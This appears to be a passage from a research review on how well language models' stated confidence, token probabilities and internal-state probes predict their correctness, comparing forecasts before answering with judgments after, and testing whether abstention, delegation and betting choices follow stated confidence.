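|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number given with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| P(True), requested afterwards | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement with repeated answers | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |

DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight. Moving one DeepSeek error from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower its AUROC by 0.11, so the differences between the first two formats could come from one answer. The AUROC for repeated answers was too far below the other two for one answer to explain the gap. All three repeats matched the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Averaging the stated number with the agreement score did not reliably improve AUROC, in the statistical sense, for either model.

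### Rewording the request

Meyer and colleagues also paraphrased the confidence question and, separately, asked for the probability that the same answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 1. Scores changed by an average of 0.04 to 0.08, depending on the model and the wording. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so someone who accepts only answers above that threshold would accept a different set depending on the wording.

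Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, reworded the instruction to answer rather than the question about confidence. They tested ten confidence methods on 11 models with 1,000 questions from each of four sets, all in English. They proposed three measures:

- Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence across ten versions of the prompt that lead to equivalent answers, averaged over questions.
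- Stability is the same calculation across repeated answers with the same meaning.
- Sensitivity is how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

On a set of science questions, verbal confidence scored 0.99 for robustness and 1.00 for stability, but only 0.03 for sensitivity. It was steady largely because it hardly changed with the answer, which is a failure in a measure that is supposed to judge a particular answer. P(True), computed here from token probabilities, scored 0.95, 0.97 and 0.18 on the same measures. P(IK) had a sensitivity of zero, but this is not a fault because P(IK) forecasts success rather than judging a particular answer.

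AUROC can be high despite this failure. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave every answer to a question the same confidence, based only on the question's difficulty, and the AUROC was still 0.83. To test whether a model's confidence also depends on whether its answer is correct, evaluators should therefore compare its confidence in right and wrong answers to the same question.

Another problem with confidence expressed in words such as "probably" is that the words change meaning between tasks. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. For each hedging phrase, they calculated the average consistency of a model's repeated answers when it used that phrase, then used this average to predict consistency on new questions. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 within the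 same task and 0.26 on other tasks.

The order of the phrases seemed more consistent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rank correlation between tasks was 0.86, but it fell to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. Much of the apparent consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

### Choosing between two questions

A model can also be asked which of two questions it is more confident about, so it doesn't have to give a number or use hedging words. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this method on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions, using models with no special training for the task and showing each model its own answers along with the questions. The researchers measured accuracy on only the most confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off.

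Pairwise choices raised this score above that of stated numbers by 6.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 405B, 4.1 for GPT-4, 3.2 for both Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and 1.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the gains may differ for current ones. Some of the improvement may come from fewer ties, since the researchers broke ties between stated numbers at random.

The pairwise method needs up to 15 comparisons per question, so it is fairer to compare it with a method that samples 15 answers with stated confidences and combines them. The pairwise method beat this baseline by 4.9 points for Llama and by 0.8 to 1.8 points for GPT-4, Gemini and GPT-4o, but did slightly worse for Claude. It also did worse for Llama on all three commonsense question sets.

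Hiding the answers lowered GPT-4o's score from 87.2% to 81.9%, not far below the 84.0% it achieved with stated numbers. Without the answers, the model had to predict success instead of judging finished work, so the 5.3-point drop reflects both a different task and less information. The drop also shows how much of the ranking GPT-4o could produce from the questions alone.

### Reasoning before the number

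Reasoning can make a model's numerical confidence ratings much more informative. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested DeepSeek-R1-32B on 270 questions, mostly factual or mathematical. They set a reasoning length in advance, and if the model finished early, they added the word "Wait," to make it continue. The model then gave an answer and a confidence rating.

Verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 with no reasoning and 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%. Because many answers had changed, these two AUROCs don't compare confidence in the same answers. The factual questions allow a closer comparison, because about 200 tokens of reasoning barely changed accuracy (from 51% to 53%) but raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. Sampling ten short answers and measuring how much their meanings varied used a similar number of tokens and had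 an AUROC of 0.89.

Podolak and Verma then gave only DeepSeek's reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it predict DeepSeek's answer. GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty about that prediction identified DeepSeek's errors almost as well (AUROC 0.84) as DeepSeek's own confidence did (0.85). The two scores correlated at 0.57. Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no direct access to its uncertainty, and that its stated confidence summarises the alternatives it has written out.

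The experiment does not establish that much. A correlation of 0.57 leaves about two thirds of the variation in the rankings unexplained. DeepSeek was also instructed to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and the published example includes remarks such as "I'm pretty confident about that." The second model could have used those remarks, which might reflect an internal estimate.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind found direct evidence of such an estimate in another model, Gemma 3 27B without reasoning. They copied the model's internal state at the line break just after a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence answer. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised it. The model processes text in order, so at that line break it had not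 yet reached the request for a confidence rating. The internal states also predicted stated confidence better than token probabilities alone.

The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that a model's verbal confidence can draw on both an estimate formed while answering and alternatives raised during reasoning. Verbal and token-probability confidence could therefore disagree even if both were measured perfectly, because verbal confidence contains information that the token probabilities lack.

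### Signs that the measurement caused the disagreement

When a model's stated confidence scores cluster at 9 or 10 out of 10, they will almost inevitably have a low correlation with confidence measured in another format. An evaluator should therefore check how the scores are distributed before concluding that the model is inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues advise against using such clustered scores to make fine distinctions.

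Next, the evaluator can repeat one format with different wording. If two wordings of the same request differ as much as the two formats do, format is probably not the cause of the disagreement. Text placed before the prompt can also affect the result. Zhang and colleagues found that criticism, approval and even irrelevant remarks there all raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probabilities.

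For token probabilities, the main check is to recalculate them in the prompt that produced the answer. If a disagreement with another confidence measure then disappears, the choice of prompt caused it. Differences in prompts may explain some contradictions between published results. Of the 15 methods from 12 studies that Kim and Kang reviewed, only 11 had a full description of the text before the scored answer. Six of those 11 used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and five used one that did.

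If two prompts differ in ECE but little in ranking, this suggests a mismatch of scale, which recalibration on separate questions can often correct. But the correction has to be fitted to scores from the same prompt. When Kim and Kang applied a correction fitted on one prompt to scores from another, the Brier score was 0.05 to 0.15 worse on average than with a correction fitted on the prompt that produced the scores.

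Finally, someone should read the confident answers that the marker rejected. Meyer and colleagues did this and dropped one disputed question, which raised measured accuracy from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet. Because they rechecked only answers first marked wrong, any wrong answers first marked right remained, so it is better to check a sample of both.

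## Comparing forecasts before answering with judgments after

An evaluator can use three requests to compare a model's forecast with its judgment on the same question. The evaluator first shows the model the question and asks for the probability that it will answer correctly, then asks for the answer in a second request. In the third, the evaluator shows the question and the answer and asks for the probability that the answer is correct, leaving out the forecast so that the model can't repeat it. The evaluator then scores both probabilities against whether the answer was correct.

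### Seven models before and after answering

Kale used this procedure on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from nine datasets, three each for factual recall, logic and mathematics. For the forecasts, Kale told the models to think briefly about the problem's complexity, the number of steps and what might go wrong, without solving it. When answering, the models always picked the most probable token, so each model had in effect only one possible answer to each question. Forecasts and judgments therefore had largely the same target.

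In the table, each cell gives the forecast's score followed by the judgment's.

| Model | Facts, ECE | Facts, AUROC | Logic, ECE | Logic, AUROC | Maths, ECE | Maths, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.38, 0.29 | 0.68, 0.69 | 0.38, 0.32 | 0.72, 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.07, 0.08 | 0.66, 0.70 | 0.34, 0.27 | 0.77, 0.70 | 0.19, 0.11 | 0.50, 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29, 0.23 | 0.59, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.55 | 0.34, 0.31 | 0.53, 0.57 |
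| Qwen3-7B | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.38, 0.35 | 0.57, 0.59 | 0.41, 0.37 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.47, 0.31 | 0.60, 0.64 | 0.37, 0.33 | 0.53, 0.58 | 0.27, 0.22 | 0.62, 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.32, 0.29 | 0.64, 0.70 | 0.39, 0.35 | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.27 | 0.63, 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.25, 0.22 | 0.67, 0.71 | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.59, 0.63 | 0.31, 0.27 | 0.66, 0.69 |

Judgments had a higher AUROC than forecasts in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and subject, and a lower ECE in 19. Most of the gains were small. Among the open models, AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.08, often less than the variation between runs, though it rose every time. The only exception for AUROC was Claude on logic, where it fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

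Kale reports that the improvement was largest in mathematics, where the average AUROC of the two closed models rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Nearly all of that gain came from Claude, whose forecasts were no better than chance. GPT-5.4 gained only 0.03. The open models gained slightly more on facts (0.05 on average) than on mathematics (0.03), so the evidence that answering helps most in mathematics comes from one model.

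These models would probably have a lower ECE in ordinary use, because Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. For example, a model that solves 95% of school arithmetic problems and always states 95% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on the full dataset, but its ECE would be at least 0.30 on a set chosen this way. AUROC does not depend on the mix of right and wrong answers in this way.

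### Confidence read from the models' internal states

For the five open models, Kale also trained linear probes on the internal state at the end of the forecast and judgment prompts, and tested them on questions not used in training. The probes outperformed stated confidence at both stages. AUROC improved by 0.05 to 0.11 for forecasts and by 0.07 to 0.15 for judgments. ECE fell by 0.17 to 0.20 on facts and logic. In mathematics, it fell by only 0.01 for forecasts and 0.06 for judgments.

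Some of the fall in ECE comes from training the probes on marked answers, which show how often the model is right. A fairer test would first recalibrate the stated numbers on the same answers. But ordinary recalibration keeps the numbers in the same order, so it could not close the gap in AUROC.

Judgments take 2.3 to 2.5 times as much computation as forecasts, because the model has to answer first. Kale therefore tried to predict the later probe's score from the earlier internal state. The new predictor D minimises the sum of (D(h_i) − t_i)² over the training questions, where h_i is the earlier state and t_i is the later probe's score on question i.

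| Subject | Earlier probe, AUROC | New predictor, AUROC | Later probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The new predictor closes 58%, 72% and 53% of the gap between the two probes. (Kale gives 66%, 59% and 32%, which do not follow from these averages and may be averages of each model's percentage.) The new predictor uses the same internal state as the earlier probe, so the improvement must come from better training rather than extra information. This is probably because the later probe's scores can take intermediate values, while the marks are only right or wrong.

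Kale also found that the new predictor had a lower ECE than the earlier probe when each had only 25 training examples. But the new predictor's targets came from the later probe, which was trained on the full training set. Because those targets were probe scores, the experiment does not show that a model's forecasts predict the judgments it will state.

### The same comparison in Marathi

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) repeated the comparison in Marathi, an Indian language, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Translating the English questions changed the ECE of forecasts and judgments by between −0.02 and +0.05. Native speakers wrote 201 new questions about local events. Both models' forecasts and judgments were poor on these questions, though the judgments were still better.

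| Model | Forecast ECE | Judgment ECE | Forecast AUROC | Judgment AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The Marathi study also includes English results, but they do not independently confirm those of the seven-model study. The two papers describe different sets of questions, yet 22 of the 24 English ECE and AUROC figures match after rounding. The other two are ECEs for logic. Claude's ECE on logic falls from 0.34 to 0.27 after answering in the seven-model study but rises from 0.34 to 0.47 in the Marathi study. The Brier score in the Marathi study also worsens, from 0.32 to 0.46, which is consistent with the rise in ECE. Claude's judgments on logic may therefore have been worse than its forecasts in both calibration and ranking.

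The Marathi study also capped every output at 450 tokens. This may have cut off long solutions, and an unfinished answer is easy to recognise as a failure. That could explain part of Claude's large improvement in mathematics.

Two annotators sorted 200 of the wrong answers by type of error. Answers containing invented facts had the highest confidence, with a mean forecast of 0.84 and a mean judgment of 0.76. The change from forecast to judgment did not differ significantly between types of error, so it was little help in telling them apart.

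### Models that became more overconfident after answering

Confidence in those wrong answers generally fell once the model had answered, but in older models it often rose. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had people and chatbots play a short practice round with feedback, then forecast how many items they would get right in the main round. After the main round, the participants estimated how many they had got right. The tasks were identifying sketches, answering trivia that was hard to look up, and answering questions about an unnamed university. The chatbots dated from 2024 and early 2025, and each repeated a task 30 or 100 times.

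Each cell below gives the average forecast, the average number correct and the average estimate afterwards.

| | Sketches (of 20) | Trivia (of 22) | University (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1, 12.4, 12.9 | 11.2, 11.5, 9.7 | 18.0, 15.5, 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 13.2, 12.5, 16.1 | 17.1, 13.8, 17.2 | 22.7, 16.3, 22.9 |
| Gemini | 10.0, 0.9, 14.4 | 14.8, 9.8, 16.5 | 17.8, 16.7, 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | – | 14.1, 16.2, 15.1 | 18.9, 19.3, 20.3 |
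| Claude Haiku | – | 14.8, 13.2, 13.7 | 18.0, 14.1, 17.5 |

The chatbots' estimates rose after the task in eight of ten cases, although two of ChatGPT's rises were tiny. Sonnet's forecast for trivia had been too low, so the rise made its estimate more accurate. Haiku was the only chatbot whose estimates fell, and they became more accurate both times. People's estimates fell in all three tasks. Cash and colleagues suggest that people notice how hard a task feels while doing it and that chatbots have no such experience, but Haiku's results don't fit this explanation well.

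In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in three models from 2024. They showed each model ten questions at a time. In one version, the model estimated how many it could answer correctly and gave its answers in response to a separate prompt. In the other, it answered all ten and estimated its score in the same reply. On graduate-level chemistry, GPT-4o's average estimate was 51% before answering and 69% after, while its accuracy was near 38% in both versions. The estimate before answering was lower than the one after in six of nine combinations of subject and level, equal in two and higher in one.

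The gap was larger on 100 short factual questions, where GPT-4o's average estimate of its chance of being correct was 25% before answering and 78% after. It got 36% right both times. The published ECE for the estimates made before answering is 0.06, but ECE can't be smaller than the difference between the average estimate and the accuracy, which is 11 points here, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

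Lower confidence before answering did not always improve calibration. Llama 3 70B answered about 90% of college biology questions correctly, and its ECE was 0.17 before answering and 0.05 after. Xu and colleagues report ECE but not AUROC, so the lower estimates could reflect a general drop in confidence rather than a better ability to identify hard questions.

A model may also raise its confidence in an answer because the answer is its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests this by asking models for their confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. The four values should add up to 100%, but the totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answer, and from about 198% to 315% when the same answer appeared as the model's own.

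It is unclear why Kale's models usually became better calibrated after answering while many of the older models became more overconfident. Kale's models are newer, and Kale asked about single questions rather than totals. None of these studies varies one of these factors while holding the other constant.

### Better ranking with more overconfidence

Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give a numerical forecast before answering and a numerical judgment after. On trivia, its judgments separated right answers from wrong ones better than its forecasts did, but they were also more overconfident.

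| | Mean forecast | Mean judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 0.641 | 0.813 |
| Questions answered wrongly | 0.514 | 0.540 |
| Gap | 0.127 | 0.273 |

Confidence rose a lot for right answers and slightly for wrong ones, so the gap between them more than doubled. But the model was right only 63% of the time, and overall mean confidence rose from 0.59 to 0.71, so the model went from slightly underconfident (by 0.04) to overconfident (by 0.08).

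Cash and colleagues' chatbots may have improved in a similar way, but their study can't be used to check. The chatbots rated each answer as they went along but made forecasts only for whole rounds, so there is no earlier ranking of individual answers to compare with the later one. Gemini's ratings of individual sketches had an AUROC of 0.74, even though it got fewer than one sketch in 20 right and estimated that it got more than 14 right. That AUROC is uncertain because it is based on about 28 correct guesses.

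### Forecasts that are already judgments

A reasoning model can solve the problem while preparing its forecast. The forecast then depends on a draft answer as well as the question, which makes it a judgment of that draft. Forecasts will look more accurate and more like judgments, even if the model cannot tell how well it will do until it has tried. The evaluator may not be able to see when this happens, because many companies hide their models' reasoning.

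The simplest remedy is to instruct the model not to solve the problem, but nobody can check whether a model with hidden reasoning has followed the instruction. A short limit on the reply is safer. Kale gave the open models 32 tokens for each confidence reply, too few to work through most of the problems. The 450 tokens Kale gave the closed models in the Marathi study would be enough to answer a trivia question and solve some short problems.

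Turning reasoning off, as Barkan and colleagues did, prevents a model from working out the answer in writing before it forecasts, though it can still recall a simple fact. But the forecast then comes from a weaker version of the model than the one that will do the task. Podolak and Verma found that reasoning made stated confidence more informative, so comparing a forecast made without reasoning to a judgment made with it mixes the effect of having seen the answer with the effect of having had time to think. Asking for the judgment with reasoning off as well would help to separate the two.

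Finlay and colleagues instead trained their models to write the forecast before they began reasoning, in the same reply as the answer. This leaves the model free to reason about the task. But the method requires being able to train the model, and forecasts tended to collapse to a few values unless the researchers first trained the models on forecasting alone. Accuracy on mathematics was 0.9 and 1.6 percentage points lower than that of models trained only to be correct. The larger model's forecasts were also nearly useless on trivia, averaging 0.899 for questions it got right and 0.885 for those it got wrong.

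Two other designs avoid the problem. With access to the model's internal state and enough marked answers, the evaluator can use a probe to read that state before the model writes any of its forecast. Alternatively, the model can forecast its score before it sees the questions, as in the experiments by Cash and colleagues. The model then can't solve the questions before forecasting, but its forecast doesn't tell the evaluator anything about individual questions.

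### The correlation between forecasts and judgments

All of these studies report the accuracy of each measure, but none gives the correlation between a model's forecasts and its judgments on the same questions. Kale and Finlay et al. collected both a forecast and a judgment for every question, so the correlation could be calculated from their data. Cash et al. and Xu et al. have only totals for groups of questions.

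Across the seven models in Kale's table, AUROC before answering correlates with AUROC after answering at 0.94 for facts, 0.95 for logic and 0.37 for mathematics. Leaving out Claude raises the mathematics correlation above 0.99. Models whose forecasts rank questions well therefore tend to give judgments that rank answers well. But seven models is a very small sample, and the pattern could reflect general ability, since the larger models tended to do better at both. The correlations also do not show that a model's forecast and judgment on any one question are close.

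The 2025 study *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* compared people's confidence in themselves before and after planning tasks on which they could ask an AI for advice. Each extra point of confidence beforehand went with about 0.55 extra points afterwards. This is a regression slope, so it cannot be compared directly with a correlation.

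## Comparing stated confidence with choices that depend on it

A model usually faces no penalty for stating 90% confidence in a wrong answer. But when it must choose whether to attempt a task, decline it or bet on it, overconfidence leads to worse results. The best choice depends on the model's chance of success, so the choice it makes is another measure of self-prediction. An evaluator can infer a probability from that choice and compare it with the probability the model states.

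### What a choice implies about confidence

Suppose that, compared with declining, success gains the model G and failure costs it L. Accepting is worthwhile if pG > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to p > L/(G + L). With the coding contracts described earlier, G and L are both $1, so the threshold is 0.5 for a model that maximizes average profit. One choice gives only a bound on p, but the evaluator can narrow the range by changing the penalty. A model that accepts a task at a penalty of $1 and declines it at $3 has an implied probability between 0.5 and 0.75.

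Risk aversion raises the threshold because it makes losing a dollar matter more than gaining one. Let u(w) be the value the model places on having w dollars, so that L = u(w) − u(w − 1) and G = u(w + 1) − u(w). If u is the logarithm of wealth, a model with $2 has L = 0.69 and G = 0.41, so its threshold is 0.63. With $10, its threshold is 0.53.

Delegation has a simpler threshold. To get as many questions right as possible, a model should hand a question to a teammate whenever the teammate is more likely to answer it correctly.

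The size of a bet can show the exact probability a bettor assigns to an outcome. Suppose a ticket costs q dollars and pays $1 if the outcome occurs. A bettor who thinks the outcome has probability p, and who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, stakes a fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) of its money. If the ticket costs $0.25 and the bettor stakes $13.33 out of $100, its implied probability is 0.35. In a pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet fictional coins on whether other models would answer correctly. Bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, against about 74% for bets under 1,000.

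### Coding contracts that can lose money

Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine of these $1 contracts in a row, keeping its earlier decisions, code and results in the conversation. The tasks came from a pool of 271 that all the models originally tested had solved and a pool of 193 that they had all failed. The researchers used each of the 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks once, so half the tasks were solvable. Always accepting or always declining would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

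Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, learned to decline more contracts. By the fifth, it was accepting about half the time, although its average stated probability had fallen only slightly and was still above 0.5. Its AUROC did not improve, so the extra profit came from declining more contracts rather than from choosing better among them. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate or its stated confidence, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. Every model remained overconfident in its stated probabilities.

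A small fall in confidence can cause a large fall in acceptance if many forecasts are near the threshold. For example, if a model states 75% confidence for most contracts and accepts only above 70%, a fall of six points makes it decline most of them. The instructions may also have contributed, since they described failing an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence, although GPT-4.1 had the same instructions.

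To test whether the decisions followed the models' stated confidence, Barkan and colleagues grouped contracts by the model's profit so far. Within each group, they found the confidence level that best separated acceptances from refusals. These thresholds reproduced nearly all of every model's decisions. They conclude that the models made roughly rational decisions given their own probabilities, which were too high.

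The agreement is less convincing for models that accept nearly every contract. If a model accepts 95% of contracts, a confidence threshold of zero will reproduce 95% of its decisions even if its stated confidence is random. Sonnet 3.5 declined about half of its later contracts, so a good match is harder to get by chance.

The researchers also calculated u(w) from the thresholds and found that every model preferred more money to less, as a rational agent would. This finding adds no evidence, because the equation that holds at the threshold, p(u(w + 1) − u(w)) = (1 − p)(u(w) − u(w − 1)), makes u rise with wealth for any threshold between 0 and 1. The thresholds do show risk aversion, because they are above 0.5.

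### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

Barkan and colleagues had each model give its probability and its decision in the same reply, but that alone probably doesn't explain why the two agreed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also asked for both together and found much less agreement. Its models could answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining scored zero, so answering had a positive expected score only if the probability of being right was above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold rises from 0.5 at a penalty of 1 to 0.91 at 10 and 0.99 at 100.

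The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, and their stated confidence changed little. At penalties up to 5, their decisions usually matched the threshold, but so would those of any model that answers every question and always states at least 84% confidence. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions matched its stated confidence on only 26% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

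Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' own decisions with ones made by applying the threshold to their stated confidence. On HLE, this raised GPT-5-mini's average penalty-adjusted score at high penalties from −0.54 to −0.09. They take such gains as evidence that the models' confidence is useful but that the models don't use it. However, abstaining on every question would have scored zero, higher than any of the ten models under this rule.

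### Measuring confidence before offering the choice

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether GPT-4o's confidence predicts when it abstains. They first asked it 1,000 factual questions with four options and recorded its token-probability confidence, rescaled to match accuracy on separate questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The earlier confidence predicted abstention much better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. This threshold could differ with another prompt, because the one used included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

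To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers added a pattern associated with high confidence, or its reverse, to the internal state of Gemma 3 27B while it processed a question. The model abstained 28.2% of the time with no change, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The researchers estimate that shifts in confidence explain 67% of the effect, and that changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision explain 26%.

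The experiment shows that this internal pattern affects abstention, but the 67% is harder to interpret. The researchers derived the pattern by comparing questions on which the best answer was far more probable than abstaining with questions on which the two probabilities were closer. Their measure of the shift in confidence also included the probability of abstaining, which is nearly the same as the outcome they wanted to explain. A strong link between the measure and the outcome was therefore likely from the start.

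In a further test, the prompt set the confidence threshold for answering. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it did not apply the threshold accurately. At a threshold of only 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80%. Gemma 3 rarely abstained under the same instructions, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most often at a threshold of 100%.

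### Confidence that predicts the decision better than the truth

Verbal confidence also helped predict abstention in that study, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran (2026) followed up in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, using eight models and four question sets. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence with no mention of abstaining. Later, it was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know."

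Kumaran found that verbal confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token-probability confidence predicted both about equally well.

A higher AUROC for decisions than for correctness does not by itself show that verbal confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence, of which nine are right, and ten with 60% confidence, of which six are right. The model is perfectly calibrated. If it withholds every answer below 70%, its confidence predicts its decisions with an AUROC of 1 but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70.

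Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that token probabilities could predict and tested the remainder. In the four models that did not reason before answering, the remainder of one verbal measure still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, separate from the evidence that the answer is right.

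Another possible explanation is that a model misjudges certain answers in the same way each time it looks at them. If it uses that mistaken estimate both to rate its confidence and to make its decision, the leftover part of its confidence will predict the decision but not correctness. Some of the extra agreement may also come from the two tasks' shared format, since in both the model reads and evaluates its own finished answer, while token probabilities come from choosing the answer.

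Internal states show that the basis for the decision whether to abstain forms early. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe of the state just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had any information about abstaining. A probe of the same state predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness.

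### Delegation without stated confidence

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, designed a game in which a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, without ever reporting its confidence. The goal is for the two of them to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt includes results from an earlier round that show how good the teammate is. Ackerman tested the model on the same questions beforehand to find out which ones it could answer.

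Models could play this game fairly well by delegating questions that merely look hard, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, length and human difficulty ratings. With these controls, the highest correlation between delegating a question and having earlier answered it wrong was 0.3, across 17 models and four question sets. The models were released in 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones tended to do better. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured how widely they had spread their probability over the possible answers. The correlation between that spread and delegating was nearly 0.5 for the best model. The correlation with correctness should be lower, since an unsure model will sometimes guess right.

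Some models hardly delegated even when the teammate had been right every time. In *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same game, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too rarely. The pattern was broadly the same when there was no teammate and models could pass instead, so it probably reflects a general tendency to answer or hold back rather than a misjudgment of the teammate. An evaluator who treated the delegation rate as a direct measure of confidence would mistake that tendency for high or low confidence.

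### Bets against stated beliefs

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) report the sharpest conflict between models' statements and their choices. They asked seven models for the probability of future events, using 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, they gave the models the market odds and asked them to bet. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time.

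Most of the models could do the betting task. When offered unfair odds on a fair coin toss, every model except Gemma 2 9B consistently chose the better side. Bets on the Metaculus questions also agreed closely between two versions of the task that assumed different attitudes to risk.

A model might reasonably move its estimate toward the market price after seeing it, and its bet would stay on the same side. If a model's first estimate is 0.7 and the price is 0.5, any estimate between the two still favours the original bet. A model that reverses its bet must have formed a substantially different estimate or failed to act on the one it had. A reversal is weaker evidence of inconsistency when the first estimate was close to the price, because a small change is enough to switch sides.

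Two other experiments by Pal and colleagues come closer to testing self-prediction than these bets, which are about world events rather than the models themselves. In one, models could search for the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. In the other, a user told them their answer was wrong, and they could keep it or change it. The researchers sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and tested whether models searched less often, or kept their answers more often, as confidence rose. A score of 1 meant a perfectly consistent ranking. Most models had moderately positive scores. On user challenges, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. Averaging within groups removes much of the noise, so the link between confidence and choice on individual questions is probably weaker than these scores suggest.

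### Conversation, task or model

The results conflict less when separated by what each study required of the model's threshold.

| Study | Confidence and choice requested | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | Together | Any; fitted afterwards | Choices closely match confidence |
| Kumaran | Separately | Any; only ranking matters | Confidence predicts choices |
| Pal and colleagues, searches and challenges | Separately | Any; only ranking matters | Moderate agreement for most models |
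| Kumaran and colleagues, final test | Separately | Set by the prompt | Choices follow confidence, but with the wrong threshold |
| Wang and colleagues | Together | Set by the penalty | Choices barely respond to the penalty |
| Pal and colleagues, bets | Separately | Set by the market price | Many bets on the wrong side |

Models usually act more cautiously on answers they are less confident in when the task doesn't require a particular confidence threshold, but they often fail to apply a threshold that the task sets. Their choices therefore tend to follow the ranking of their stated confidence but not its level. Kumaran's study and Wang and colleagues' study both included Gemini 3 Flash and used HLE questions. Kumaran's reasoning models tended to withhold the answers they had given lower confidence, while the models Wang and colleagues tested did not abstain more as the penalty for wrong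 answers rose.

The table also shows that asking in a single conversation is neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement, though it may still help. When Pal and colleagues had three small open models state their confidence along with their answers, consistency under user challenges rose by 0.19 as measured with sampling agreement, but by only 0.01 with token probabilities.

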